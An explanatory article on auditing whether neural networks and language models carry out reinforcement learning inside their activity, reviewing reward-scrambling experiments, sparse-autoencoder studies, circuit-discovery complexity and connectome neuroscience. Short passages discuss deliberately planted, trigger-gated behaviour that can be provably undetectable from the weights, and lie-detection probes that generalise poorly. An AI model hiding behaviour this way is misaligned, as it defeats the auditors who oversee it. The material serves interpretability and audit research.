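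One task was the Game of 24, where the player makes 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 problems within 50 attempts. When it made independent attempts and only the best one was kept, it solved 49%, even with a perfect checker choosing the best. It solved 47% and 44% with two methods in which it wrote comments on its own work.

However, GPT-4.1 also produced the rewards, by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24. In principle, the model could have worked out everything in the ratings while solving the problem. The improvement may therefore be more like the effect of giving the Sokoban network extra computing time than like a bandit player learning which arm gives rewards.

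Two other tests used outside rewards. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, the game itself awards the points. GPT-4.1 mini did about 20% better there than with the comparison methods. In the other test, the task was to write abstracts for papers published after the model's training data ended, with a score for how much of the real abstract's wording appeared. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while the comparison methods soon levelled off. The model couldn't have remembered these abstracts, so this is the study's best evidence that it used the reward. (This kind of score can also rise when a text simply gets longer.)

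Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero. But in the Game of 24, a reward of zero means that a step can't lead to 24, so this control replaced the rewards with false ones instead of just removing information.

Song and colleagues also looked at attention in Qwen3-32B, an open model. In 597 of 2,048 attention heads (29%, compared with the 5% expected by chance), attention to an earlier response correlated with its reward. The heads might have been responding to the reward itself, or to differences in the wording or position of the responses.

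Language models have done less well on simple bandits. Song and colleagues acknowledge that models in earlier studies often needed artificial help and still couldn't match standard algorithms.

### Changing the rewards but keeping the attempts

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control, similar to scrambling a bandit network's reward input. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B, a fairly small model, programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks, and included up to ten earlier attempts in each prompt. Each program's reward was the fraction of automatic tests it passed. They compared true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards, which gave the best attempts the worst scores.

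In all four conditions, the model did better than with independent attempts, by a similar amount in each. Flipping the rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems.

The model's accumulated attempts could differ between conditions, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they fixed five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. Across six models and 360 combinations of model and problem, true rewards beat independent attempts in 147. True rewards also beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147.

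This count probably understates the effect of reward, because a tie counts as evidence that reward doesn't matter. If reward had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would rank first among the three in about 49 of the 147 cases by chance. The actual count was much lower, which suggests that ties were common.

The researchers also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated an attempt from its prompt. They generated 500 programs per condition and checked whether each had the same structure as an earlier one.

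| Contents of the prompt | Repeats the worst attempt | Repeats the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change was in the direction we would expect from a system that learns from reward. The model repeated the best attempt almost twice as often with its true reward as with the flipped one. But moving the best attempt to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the rate from 3.0% to 13.2%. Telling the model not to imitate repeated failures barely changed how often it repeated earlier attempts.

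Kwon and colleagues estimate that a reward affects the log-probability of an attempt about 14% as much as including the attempt does. That figure compares a flipped reward with no reward. Comparing the flipped reward with the true one, which seems fairer, gives about 27%.

The content of the attempts also mattered surprisingly little. On one set of programming problems, the average score was 0.245 with the model's own earlier attempts and 0.243 after the researchers shuffled the lines in the middle of each program. It fell to 0.122 when the model was given attempts at a different problem. The researchers conclude that the model mainly imitates the form of relevant attempts. Their ScienceWorld results support this less clearly, because attempts at another task helped about as much as the model's own history.

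Neither study settles what the largest current models do. Kwon and colleagues say that models with over 100 billion parameters remain untested. The reward in their programming problems may also add little information, since a model can often judge a program by reading it. A better test would use arbitrary options, such as two meaningless words with different payouts, so that the model could tell which was better only from the rewards.

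### A search for prediction errors in Llama

If a language model learns from reward, an investigator can look in its activity for the quantities that a particular learning rule would need. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2024). The model has 80 layers, which the paper calls blocks, and each outputs 8,192 numbers per token.

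A single one of those numbers often mixes several meanings. To separate them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity from features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = max(0, Ah + a)

ĥ = Bz + b

Here h is the model's activity, z is the list of features, and ĥ is the rebuilt activity. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise

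|h − ĥ|² + β × (sum of the features)²

The first term keeps the rebuilt activity close to the original, and the second pushes most features to zero. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each block and task, and compared the autoencoders' features with the values and errors of a Q-learning program given the same history. Q-learning is a form of TD learning that stores a value, Q, for each action in each state. Its TD error is calculated as if the learner will take the best action next.

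In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again to receive points. The first choice never earned points, and the same choices always led to the same result. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random choices in the first seven episodes to help it explore. Llama did better than chance and often found the best pair of choices, but the 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

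The researchers fitted rival models to Llama's choices and scored them by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, and a myopic learner, which counts only the immediate reward, scored 2,864. A model that repeats its most frequent past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The gap between Q-learning and the myopic learner is only about 5%, but it was consistent across games (p = 0.001). The myopic learner has no basis for preferring either first choice because neither earns points. Llama's choices therefore suggest that it connected the first choice to the later reward, but it could have done so without passing the value backwards through TD learning.

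A reviewer pointed out that Llama might simply have copied the best earlier episode in the prompt. The researchers added a look-up model that does this, but Q-learning still fitted Llama's choices better.

They also tested this idea in a grid world, where Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents instead of choosing its own. The agents lost a point for each step and earned one for reaching the goal. On a 5-by-5 grid with a fixed starting place, Llama and the look-up model made very similar predictions. On a 7-by-7 grid with random starting places, Llama learned to predict the moves, while the look-up model stayed around chance.

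This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out planning, because a model that located the goal and moved toward it could also predict moves from a new starting place. The rival models that the researchers fitted to Llama's choices didn't include a planner of this kind.

The grid world results also leave it unclear how Llama used the rewards. Llama predicted the agents' moves better with true rewards than with random ones, but swapping the plus and minus signs hurt its predictions less than removing the rewards did. Swapped rewards still mark the goal, because the number is different only there, so Llama may have used them partly as a landmark.

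Llama's activity contained signals that resembled TD errors. In the apple-and-orange game, the best match was a feature in block 34, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error and accounted for about a third of its variation. The match is somewhat overstated because the researchers picked the best of many features. They also averaged the TD error over the last four steps, partly because this fitted the activity well. Still, when they changed the rewards or the results of a choice halfway through a game, the feature jumped much as the TD error did. Slow drift, which can cause false matches in a probe, wouldn't produce those jumps.

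### What removing the signal shows

Demircan and colleagues then set this one feature to zero and put the rebuilt activity back into Llama. Llama earned fewer points, and its choices looked less like a Q-learner's. Its choices did not become less like a Q-learner's when they instead zeroed the feature that correlated least with the TD error. In the grid world, removing four TD-like features from four blocks made Llama's predictions much worse, while removing weakly correlated features had very little effect.

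The features therefore matter for the task, but they may not carry prediction errors, because almost any damage that makes the model's choices more random will also make them less like Q-learning. The control features may have had little influence on the model, so a fairer control would remove features that are equally active and affect the output just as much.

A prediction error also changes a value by a predictable amount. If the learning rate is 0.1 and an investigator adds 2 to the error after the player goes left, the value of going left should rise by an extra 0.2, the other values should stay the same, and later choices should shift to match. When the researchers multiplied the TD feature by −10, later activity correlated less with both values and errors. This shows that later activity depends on the feature, but it doesn't test the size or direction of an update. Such a large change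 may also have put Llama in a state it would never reach by itself.

A third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words and predicted each next word. The words were arranged in three groups of five, with a few links between the groups. The researchers compared Llama's activity with two representations of the walk. The transition matrix T gives the probability of each next word. The successor representation M adds up expected future visits to every word, with less weight on later visits.

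Llama's features correlated more strongly with M (0.62) than with T (0.49), and they also correlated with the TD errors that one would use to learn M (0.60). Removing the most TD-like feature reduced its accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible score was 25%. But TD learning isn't the only way to get M. A model that had counted the transitions could calculate it directly:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

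where I is the identity matrix, which counts the current word. Activity that resembles M is therefore weak evidence for TD learning, although the match with the TD errors is harder to explain this way.

The researchers repeated most of the analysis with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, but reported no interventions on either. Both models played the apple-and-orange game worse than Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less accurately. Yet their features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's. This suggests that finding such features in a new model wouldn't show how well it learns from reward.

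### Value-like units without rewards in the prompt

Language models also contain value-like signals when there is no reward to learn from. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from a model's activity whether its answer to a problem would be correct. The probe worked about as well with fewer than 1% of the numbers in a layer's hidden state as with all of them. They call this small set of numbers "value neurons".

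They also looked for "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. They measured that chance at the end of each paragraph by having the model finish its solution several times from that point. If a paragraph raised the chance from 0.4 to 0.9, the prediction error was about 0.5. A small set of units tracked these errors. In one example, a unit's activity dropped sharply just as the model made a logical mistake.

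In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra reinforcement learning on maths, researchers set 1% of the hidden state in a single layer to zero. When they chose value neurons, accuracy on a maths test fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Removing random units made almost no difference. Removing the value neurons from one layer changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than four percentage points.

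This doesn't necessarily mean that the units specialise in reward, because damage has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution. If damage adds a 2% risk of failure at each step, a one-step answer avoids such a failure 98% of the time, but a 40-step solution does so only about 45% of the time. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and note that some value neurons may simply be units with unusually large activity.

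More importantly, the rewards used to train the probe never appear in the prompt. The units track how likely the model is to answer correctly, and they could do that even if the model couldn't learn from rewards. To connect them to an inner RL procedure, an investigator would have to put rewards in the prompt, change them, and check whether both the units and the model's later choices respond as a learning rule predicts.

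### Do pretrained models learn by gradient descent?

A related dispute concerns learning from worked examples, where the prompt contains correct answers instead of rewards. Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems, and the transformers learned to take gradient steps in their attention layers. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites this and similar work as evidence that training on such problems produces gradient descent. It also points out that a transformer needs particular weights to implement an algorithm, and that training won't necessarily find those weights even if they exist.

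Dai and co-authors extended the claim to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, whose subtitle describes them as implicitly performing gradient descent. Shen and co-authors questioned that extension in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023).

There are good reasons to question whether the theory applies to real language models. The small transformers were trained only on sequences of related examples, which ordinary text rarely resembles. Their weights also matched the theory best without softmax and layer normalisation, which language models normally use. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that transformers may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, a claim hedged with "may" even in the paper's title. If this is right, it would bring the theory closer to real models.

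One way to test the claim is to change the order of the examples. A single gradient step adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But language models are often sensitive to order. In the programming experiment, moving one attempt to the end of the list made the model repeat it over four times as often. This result counts against the idea that these models treat their prompts as a single batch, although the experiment wasn't about regression. It doesn't rule out a procedure that takes a separate step for each example, because later examples would usually matter more then.

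Good predictions can't show whether a transformer is using gradient descent. Akyürek and co-authors showed that transformers trained on linear regression can also implement methods that calculate the best-fitting line directly. With enough examples and little noise, these methods and gradient descent give nearly the same answers.

So the claim is well supported for small transformers trained on regression, but for pretrained language models it remains unproven.

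### Recognising a familiar task

A language model might not need to learn a new rule if it already knows the right one. In Bayesian model selection, it starts with a probability for each task it knows and updates these probabilities as it reads the examples:

P(task | examples) ∝ P(task) × P(examples | task)

Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with labels. The model initially assigns a 90% probability to the rule that labels describe the reviewer's mood and 10% to the rule that they describe the film's genre. If each example is four times as likely under the genre rule, that rule's probability rises to 31% after one example, 64% after two and 88% after three. The model's answers would improve quickly, even though both rules were already represented in the model before the prompt.

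There is direct evidence that language models recognise tasks. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 1. They found features that detect which task the examples illustrate and others that encode which task to carry out. Activating the task-encoding features made the model do the task without any examples. Sparse autoencoders can reveal either TD-like signals or task recognition, so what investigators find may depend partly on which variables they compare the features with.

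Recognition would also explain why wrong answers can do little harm. Min and co-authors found in 2022 that examples with random labels helped language models nearly as much as correct ones. Kwon and colleagues think rewards work in much the same way. A prompt full of badly scored programs still shows what kind of program the user wants.

An investigator could try to separate recognition from learning by inventing a rule that is unlikely to appear in any training text. A model that learns should improve with more examples, while one that only selects from known rules should keep making errors. This test is hard to design because the model may already know a general family of rules that includes the invented one.

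The same problem affects the Llama experiments. The prompt for the apple-and-orange game began by describing Llama as "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", and in the grid world Llama predicted the moves of actual Q-learners. Llama may have recognised a kind of game or player from its training text. But recognition alone wouldn't identify which action earned the most points in a new game. To find that action, Llama had to use the rewards in the prompt, whether by updating values, planning, or some other procedure that these experiments didn't test.

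## What weights alone and activity alone leave undecided

A model's weights, together with its architecture, starting state and inputs, determine every hidden state, including any learning that takes place there. Inspecting the weights could therefore help reveal an inner learner, even though Llama's weights are the same whether its prompt contains rewards or a soup recipe.

Finding a learner in the weights is still hard. On each trial of a two-armed bandit, the network receives one of four combinations of last action and last reward, so 100 trials allow 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories. That is too many to check one by one, so an auditor needs a shortcut for working out the rule from the weights.

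### Reordered units

One obstacle is that hidden units have no natural order. Suppose unit A keeps 0.9 of its activity from one step to the next, unit B keeps 0.5, and A also sends 0.2 of its activity to B. A table of these weights has one row for each receiving unit and one column for each sending unit:

in the order A, B: (0.9, 0) and (0.2, 0.5)

in the order B, A: (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.9)

All four positions hold different numbers in the two versions, but the network does exactly the same thing. In general, if P is the table that reorders the units, the new recurrent weights are

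W′ = PWPᵀ

and the input and output weights need rearranging to match.

The 48 units of a bandit network can be ordered in about 10⁶¹ ways. In an LSTM, one can also flip the sign of what any unit stores by flipping the signs of the weights that supply its new content and those that carry its output elsewhere. Together, these changes give more than 10⁷⁵ different weight files that compute the same thing. An auditor who compared a suspicious file number by number with a library of known learners would miss nearly all the copies.

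This is mostly an inconvenience, because reordering the units destroys no information. The eigenvalues stay the same, as they did when two units stored the sum and difference of two values. In the example above, sorting the units by how much activity they keep would reveal the match. If an investigator can run both networks, it is easier to give them the same inputs and pair the units whose activity matches, allowing for reversed signs. Networks from separate training runs are harder to compare, since they usually differ in more than the order of their units.

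### Rules that appear only after certain inputs

A learning rule may also depend on what the network has already experienced. Wang and Kurth-Nelson's network learned faster when the arms kept swapping, so someone who recorded it only with stable arms would have missed the faster rate. This limitation is Kabra and colleagues' main argument for reading weights. They call activity-based methods reactive because an investigator has to know which inputs to try before a hidden ability can show up.

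In an extreme case, a gate might let rewards change a stored value only after one particular sequence of 20 actions and outcomes. There are 4²⁰ such sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, so a million random tests would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including the one that opens the gate.

Someone reading the weights has a better chance, because the gate and its connections are there even if the gate never opens. But to learn what opens it, they would have to trace its inputs back through 20 steps of activity in every unit that affects it. Unless they could work out whether any sequence opens the gate, they couldn't tell a dormant learner from a useless leftover of training.

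Ordinary training is unlikely to build such a lock, because a learning rule that never operates during training can't increase the network's reward. But someone could build one deliberately to hide a behaviour. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, behaviour planted in some kinds of network can be provably undetectable by any efficient method, even one with full access to the weights.

### What the undecidability theorem assumes

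In 1995, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a single recurrent network with 886 units can run any computer program. It follows that no general method can decide, for every such network, whether, for example, a certain unit will ever become active. That method would also solve the halting problem, which is the provably unsolvable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The proof depends on storing a list of 0s and 1s, however long, in the activity of a single unit. To add a new bit b to the list, the unit's activity q changes by

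q becomes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4

Starting from an empty list with q = 0, adding the bits 1, 0 and 1 in turn changes q to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. To read the latest bit, the network calculates 4q − 2 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. After the third bit, the calculation gives 1.4375, which becomes 1. After the second, it would have given −0.25, which becomes 0.

Each new bit makes the number two binary digits longer. A standard 32-bit number has about 24 binary digits of precision, so a real unit could store only about 12 bits this way. The theorem requires unlimited precision and time.

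A real network has neither. The 48-unit LSTM holds 96 numbers of 32 bits each, so it has at most 2³⁰⁷² states, or about 10⁹²⁵. If its input stays constant and its weights are fixed, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. So questions about what it will ever do are answerable in principle, though the search could take far longer than the age of the universe.

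Limiting the time also removes the problem, because a 100-trial episode has a finite number of possible histories, and even a network with unlimited precision can be run through all of them. The theorem rules out a general method for answering questions about all future time. It gives no reason to doubt that someone could find the learning rule in a particular bandit network.

### How long it takes to find a circuit

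For finite networks, the limit is more practical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied problems of finding circuits, the sets of units responsible for a behaviour, and showed that many are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The table shows some of the results.

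| What the investigator wants to find | For particular inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the network's output by itself | Hard | Harder still |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small set of units whose activity, copied from another run, reproduces that run's output | Hard | Hard |
| A circuit of any size that gives the output by itself, and one unit it can't do without | Quick | Unknown |
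| Units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Quick | Unknown |

Finding a small circuit that works for every input is especially hard because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. The investigator can check it on one input by running it and comparing its output with the network's. Checking it on all inputs requires showing that no input makes the two outputs differ, which is another large search.

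Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits often match a network on test data but fail elsewhere. An auditor could likewise find a circuit that reproduces a bandit network's learning on stable arms but not on arms that swap.

Keeping the network shallow or accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest size doesn't generally help. Asking for a very small circuit helps less than one might expect. A computer that tests a million sets of units per second could test every set of up to five units in a 48-unit network in about two seconds, but would need about 26,000 years for a network of 10,000 units.

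These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, assuming the usual beliefs about NP-hard problems are right. They don't show that trained networks are among those. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks with structure that makes the problem easier. They think the evidence so far counts against this, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't behave like the full network. That evidence is indirect, since the methods could have failed for other reasons.

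The proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, networks in which activity passes through a series of layers without looping back. Recurrent networks can't be easier in general, because they can imitate multi-layer perceptrons by passing activity from one group of units to the next at each step. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results also apply to searches for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons.

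The quick searches in the table can still be useful. For instance, an investigator can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The circuit needed the last unit removed, though some of the remaining units may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think a widely used method from 2023 gets interesting results because it solves a problem much like this one.

Newer methods for language models are also fast. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one whose running time grows with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. A fast method would contradict the hardness results only if it found the smallest faithful circuit in every case.

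An auditor may not need that circuit. To show that a network learns from reward, the auditor only has to find one set of units that updates a value and affects later choices. Proving that no such set exists is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every possible circuit on every possible input.

### Different connections with similar activity

Recording activity avoids some of these searches, but even on the inputs someone tried, networks with different connections can have the same activity.

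Suppose two units have equal activities, h₁ and h₂, throughout a set of tests. The next activity of a third unit is 0.9h₁ in one network and 0.4h₁ + 0.5h₂ in another. As long as h₁ and h₂ are equal, an investigator cannot tell the two networks apart from activity recordings of any length. If the investigator sets h₁ to 0.7 and leaves h₂ at 0.5, the third unit's next activity is 0.63 in the first network and 0.53 in the second.

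The best-known biological example is the small network of neurons that produces the pyloric rhythm in the stomach of crustaceans. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, with different combinations of synapse strengths and neuron properties. They found that very different combinations could produce almost indistinguishable activity.

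Later simulations support the same conclusion. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of recurrent networks that all produced the pyloric rhythm, with the neurons starting and stopping in the same order, yet seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* used 100 models with different parameters but similar output. Changes to the connections between neurons disrupted the models' rhythm less than changes to the neurons themselves. This suggests that the rhythm is an especially poor guide to connection strengths.

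But connections can sometimes be worked out from activity. *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity Alone* fitted a model to the timing of spikes in the same three-neuron circuit. The weakest connection in the fitted model was the one that doesn't exist in the animal, and the relative strengths of the others broadly matched direct measurements. For some connections, though, the data gave only a lower limit on how long their effects lasted.

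The two findings are compatible. Prinz and colleagues showed that different circuits can produce a similar overall rhythm, whereas the later study used the exact timing of individual spikes, which contains more information. That study also covered only three neurons, and earlier experiments had already established the right answer.

Details of single neurons can help in larger networks too. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026) discusses models by Pezon and co-authors in which the population's activity follows a simple path, while individual neurons' responses range from orderly to random. Two such networks could look alike on the kind of plot used for the bandit networks, and a researcher would have to look at individual units to tell them apart.

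Disturbing the network is often more informative than recording it for longer. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons can shift their timing and reveal the strengths of the connections between them. The push in the two-unit example helps for the same reason. It puts the network in a state that the original tests never reached.

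### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

Neuroscientists have tested the opposite approach, trying to predict activity from connections. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a natural test case because its wiring diagram is the most complete of any animal's.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms while recording the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

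The researchers then simulated the same experiment. They took the strengths of the connections from the wiring diagram and used gene activity to work out which were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses, but overall the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair (R² below 0).

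Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections in the wiring diagram to fit the measured responses, without adding any connections, improved the predictions, but they were still poor. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, activity matched the wiring diagram somewhat better, though still not well. One neuron has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour through a synapse but excites it overall because of these other chemicals. The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did.

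This is strong evidence against relying on an anatomical map, but weaker evidence against a weight-based audit. A complete copy of an artificial network includes details that a wiring diagram leaves out, such as the exact strength and sign of every connection. Artificial networks also have no chemicals drifting between units. The closest equivalent is information that passes between steps outside the network, such as notes that a language model can write to a file and later read. An auditor who examined only the weights would miss those notes.

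### Adding the task to the wiring

The evidence from fruit flies is more encouraging. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. It had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on the fly's wiring diagram.

The diagram showed how many synapses joined each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse was or how quickly each neuron responded. Because the researchers assumed that neurons of the same type share these properties, only 734 numbers remained unknown. They set these by training the model to detect motion in video clips, without using recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 models this way and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies.

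In one test, the models predicted whether each type of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32 types where the answer was known. The models also correctly predicted which well-studied neurons respond to moving edges and which of those neurons' inputs don't.

Both the wiring and the task mattered. Models with the correct wiring but random values for the 734 numbers did well on brightness but poorly on direction of motion. Models with only the connections between cell types, rather than between individual neurons, did poorly even after training on the task.

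Lappalainen and colleagues made their predictions by simulating the network, which a weight-based audit doesn't do. To detect the direction of motion, a neuron needs uneven inputs from several points in the visual field. The team estimated from the local wiring that 19 cell types have such inputs, but their models predicted that only 12 of these respond to motion. If the models are right, someone who relied on the local wiring alone would wrongly expect the other seven to respond to motion.

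In mammals, the link between wiring and activity is less precise. *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* examined how similar the activity of different neurons was in the mouse visual cortex. A simplified map of the neurons' connections explained 68% of the variation in that similarity, compared with 56% for the full wiring data. Simplifying the data helped, at least for the simple models in that study.

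### When a few recordings are enough

The fly models also show how activity can settle a question that wiring leaves open. All 50 models had the same wiring, but they fell into three groups according to how one type of motion-detecting neuron, T4c, behaved. T4c responded to upward motion in one group, to downward motion in another, and equally to all directions in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were almost the same, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357.

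In real flies, T4c responds to upward motion. Keeping only the models in which T4c does the same also gives the correct responses to light for two of its input neurons, whose responses are opposite in the upward and downward groups of models. One measurement was enough because the wiring and the task had already narrowed the possibilities, and because the measured neuron behaved differently between the groups.

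A single unit shows why knowing the connections makes each recording go further. Suppose the unit follows

h(t+1) = g × (0.9h(t) + 0.1r(t))

The investigator knows the 0.9 and 0.1 from the wiring, but not g, the unit's overall sensitivity. If h is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the next activity is 0.44, then g × 0.55 = 0.44, so g is 0.8. With that one observation, the investigator can predict how the unit will respond to any later reward. Without the wiring, the same observation gives only 0.5a + b = 0.44, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy.

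The difference grows with the size of the network. A fully connected network of 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights but only 1,000 sensitivities, and an investigator may not need to record every unit.

In the conference abstract *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) tested whether a network's connections and the activity of a few of its units are enough to predict the activity of the rest. They used pairs of artificial networks, the first of which stood in for a brain. They gave the second network the same connections, but not the properties of the first network's individual units, and trained it to match the activity of a few of those units. It could predict the activity of the remaining units well above chance, but not when the researchers withheld the connections.

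The number of units they needed to record depended on how many dimensions the activity varied along, not on the size of the network. Their theory also estimates which units are most worth recording. They tested the approach on networks based on two fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and another that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

Sparse connections also make activity easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict their activity from their connections and the task. When they knew which units were connected but not how strongly, the typical correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.85 with 10% of the possible connections present and 0.38 with 80%. When they also knew the approximate strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of sparsity.

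An auditor with a complete copy of an artificial network already knows every strength and sensitivity, but can use recordings to find out which states the network visits. Those states matter because the effect of a tanh unit's weights depends on its current activity. Given a typical state from a recording, the auditor can use the weights to calculate how the network would respond in that state to an untested reward. Recordings also help to label the units, as they did in the Sokoban network.

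A few recordings are likely to be most informative for networks like the bandit players, whose activity varies mainly along a few directions. A large language model handles many different tasks, so a small sample of its activity would probably leave much more undecided, unless the auditor asked about one narrow task at a time.

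## Carrying out an audit and reporting what it shows

An auditor with limited time should run the quickest tests first, because their results show whether the slower ones are worth running. The frozen-weight test is quick for a small network. Running a 48-unit network through 300 bandit episodes of 100 trials takes 30,000 steps, which an ordinary computer can finish within minutes. The table gives a full procedure for an auditor who suspects that a network contains an inner RL procedure.

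| Step | Access needed | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the suspected procedure and its rivals | Documents on the network's training and inputs | Every rival predicts a different result in at least one test | Two rivals predict the same result in every test |
| 2. Run the frozen-weight test on several task families | Queries, control of the rewards, a memory the auditor can reset | Performance rises from near chance, but not with scrambled rewards | Performance stays flat, or rises just as much with scrambled rewards |
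| 3. Record and decode hidden states | Hidden states | The probe beats the same probe on mismatched episodes and on an untrained network | The probe does no better than those controls |
| 4. Intervene | Permission to change hidden states during a run | Choices and later updates shift by the predicted amounts | Nothing changes, or random shifts have the same effect |
| 5. Use the labels to interpret the weights | Weights and architecture | Weights between labelled units carry out the suspected update | No pattern stands out from chance |
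| 6. Predict behaviour on untried inputs, then test it | Weights, and permission to run them | The prediction holds and the rivals' predictions don't | The prediction is wrong |

If the network fails step 2 on every task family, the remaining time is usually better spent on more families than on decoding.

### Choosing the rivals

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as evaluating evidence against a specified claim. For a bandit network, the claim might be that it learns which arm gives the most reward by using a prediction-error rule with a learning rate of about 0.1. Competing explanations would include a fixed habit, win-stay-lose-shift and Bayesian counting. For a language model, they would also include imitation of earlier attempts.

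The commonest mistake at this step is to accept a rule because the network scores as well as the rule would. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, examined transformers that had learned to predict the best action from a history of actions and rewards. In theory, ideal training would make them choose as Thompson sampling does. The researchers tested two properties that such a Bayesian learner must have on the bandits they used:

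- Histories with the same totals must lead to the same action probabilities.
- If the learner imagines future results using its own predictions, its action probabilities after those results must average out to its current ones.

The Bayesian player from earlier, with six wins in eight pulls, gives a simple version of the second property. Its estimate is 0.70. A win would raise that to 8/11 and a loss would lower it to 7/11, and the average is

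0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.70

The transformers consistently failed the first test. Two variants that could also predict rewards failed both tests, even when their decisions earned about as much as Thompson sampling's. The first test needs only the probability of each action, so an auditor who can't see inside a network can still run it if the developer provides those probabilities. The second works only on a network that also predicts its rewards.

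The right rule may also be missing from the list. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour. The transformer stored intermediate calculations in its memory tokens and used them when it had to choose, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free nor standard model-based planning. An auditor should therefore decide in advance how poor a fit would rule out every candidate on the list.

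### Running, decoding and intervening

In the frozen-weight test, the most common false positive is improvement that doesn't depend on reward, which Kwon and colleagues found in language models. Rewards seem to matter more on some tasks. In a creative-writing test, Song and colleagues found that asking the model for different responses without showing it rewards worked significantly worse than their full method. So the auditor needs to run the scrambled-reward control on each new network and task.

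A probe can pass the controls for slow drift and still work only on the kind of episode it was trained on. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies told by four open language models. With the most data and access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training but only 0.67 on other types. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data improved the score on the trained type and tended to lower it on the others. A value probe could fail the same way, so the auditor should train it on one task family and test it on another.

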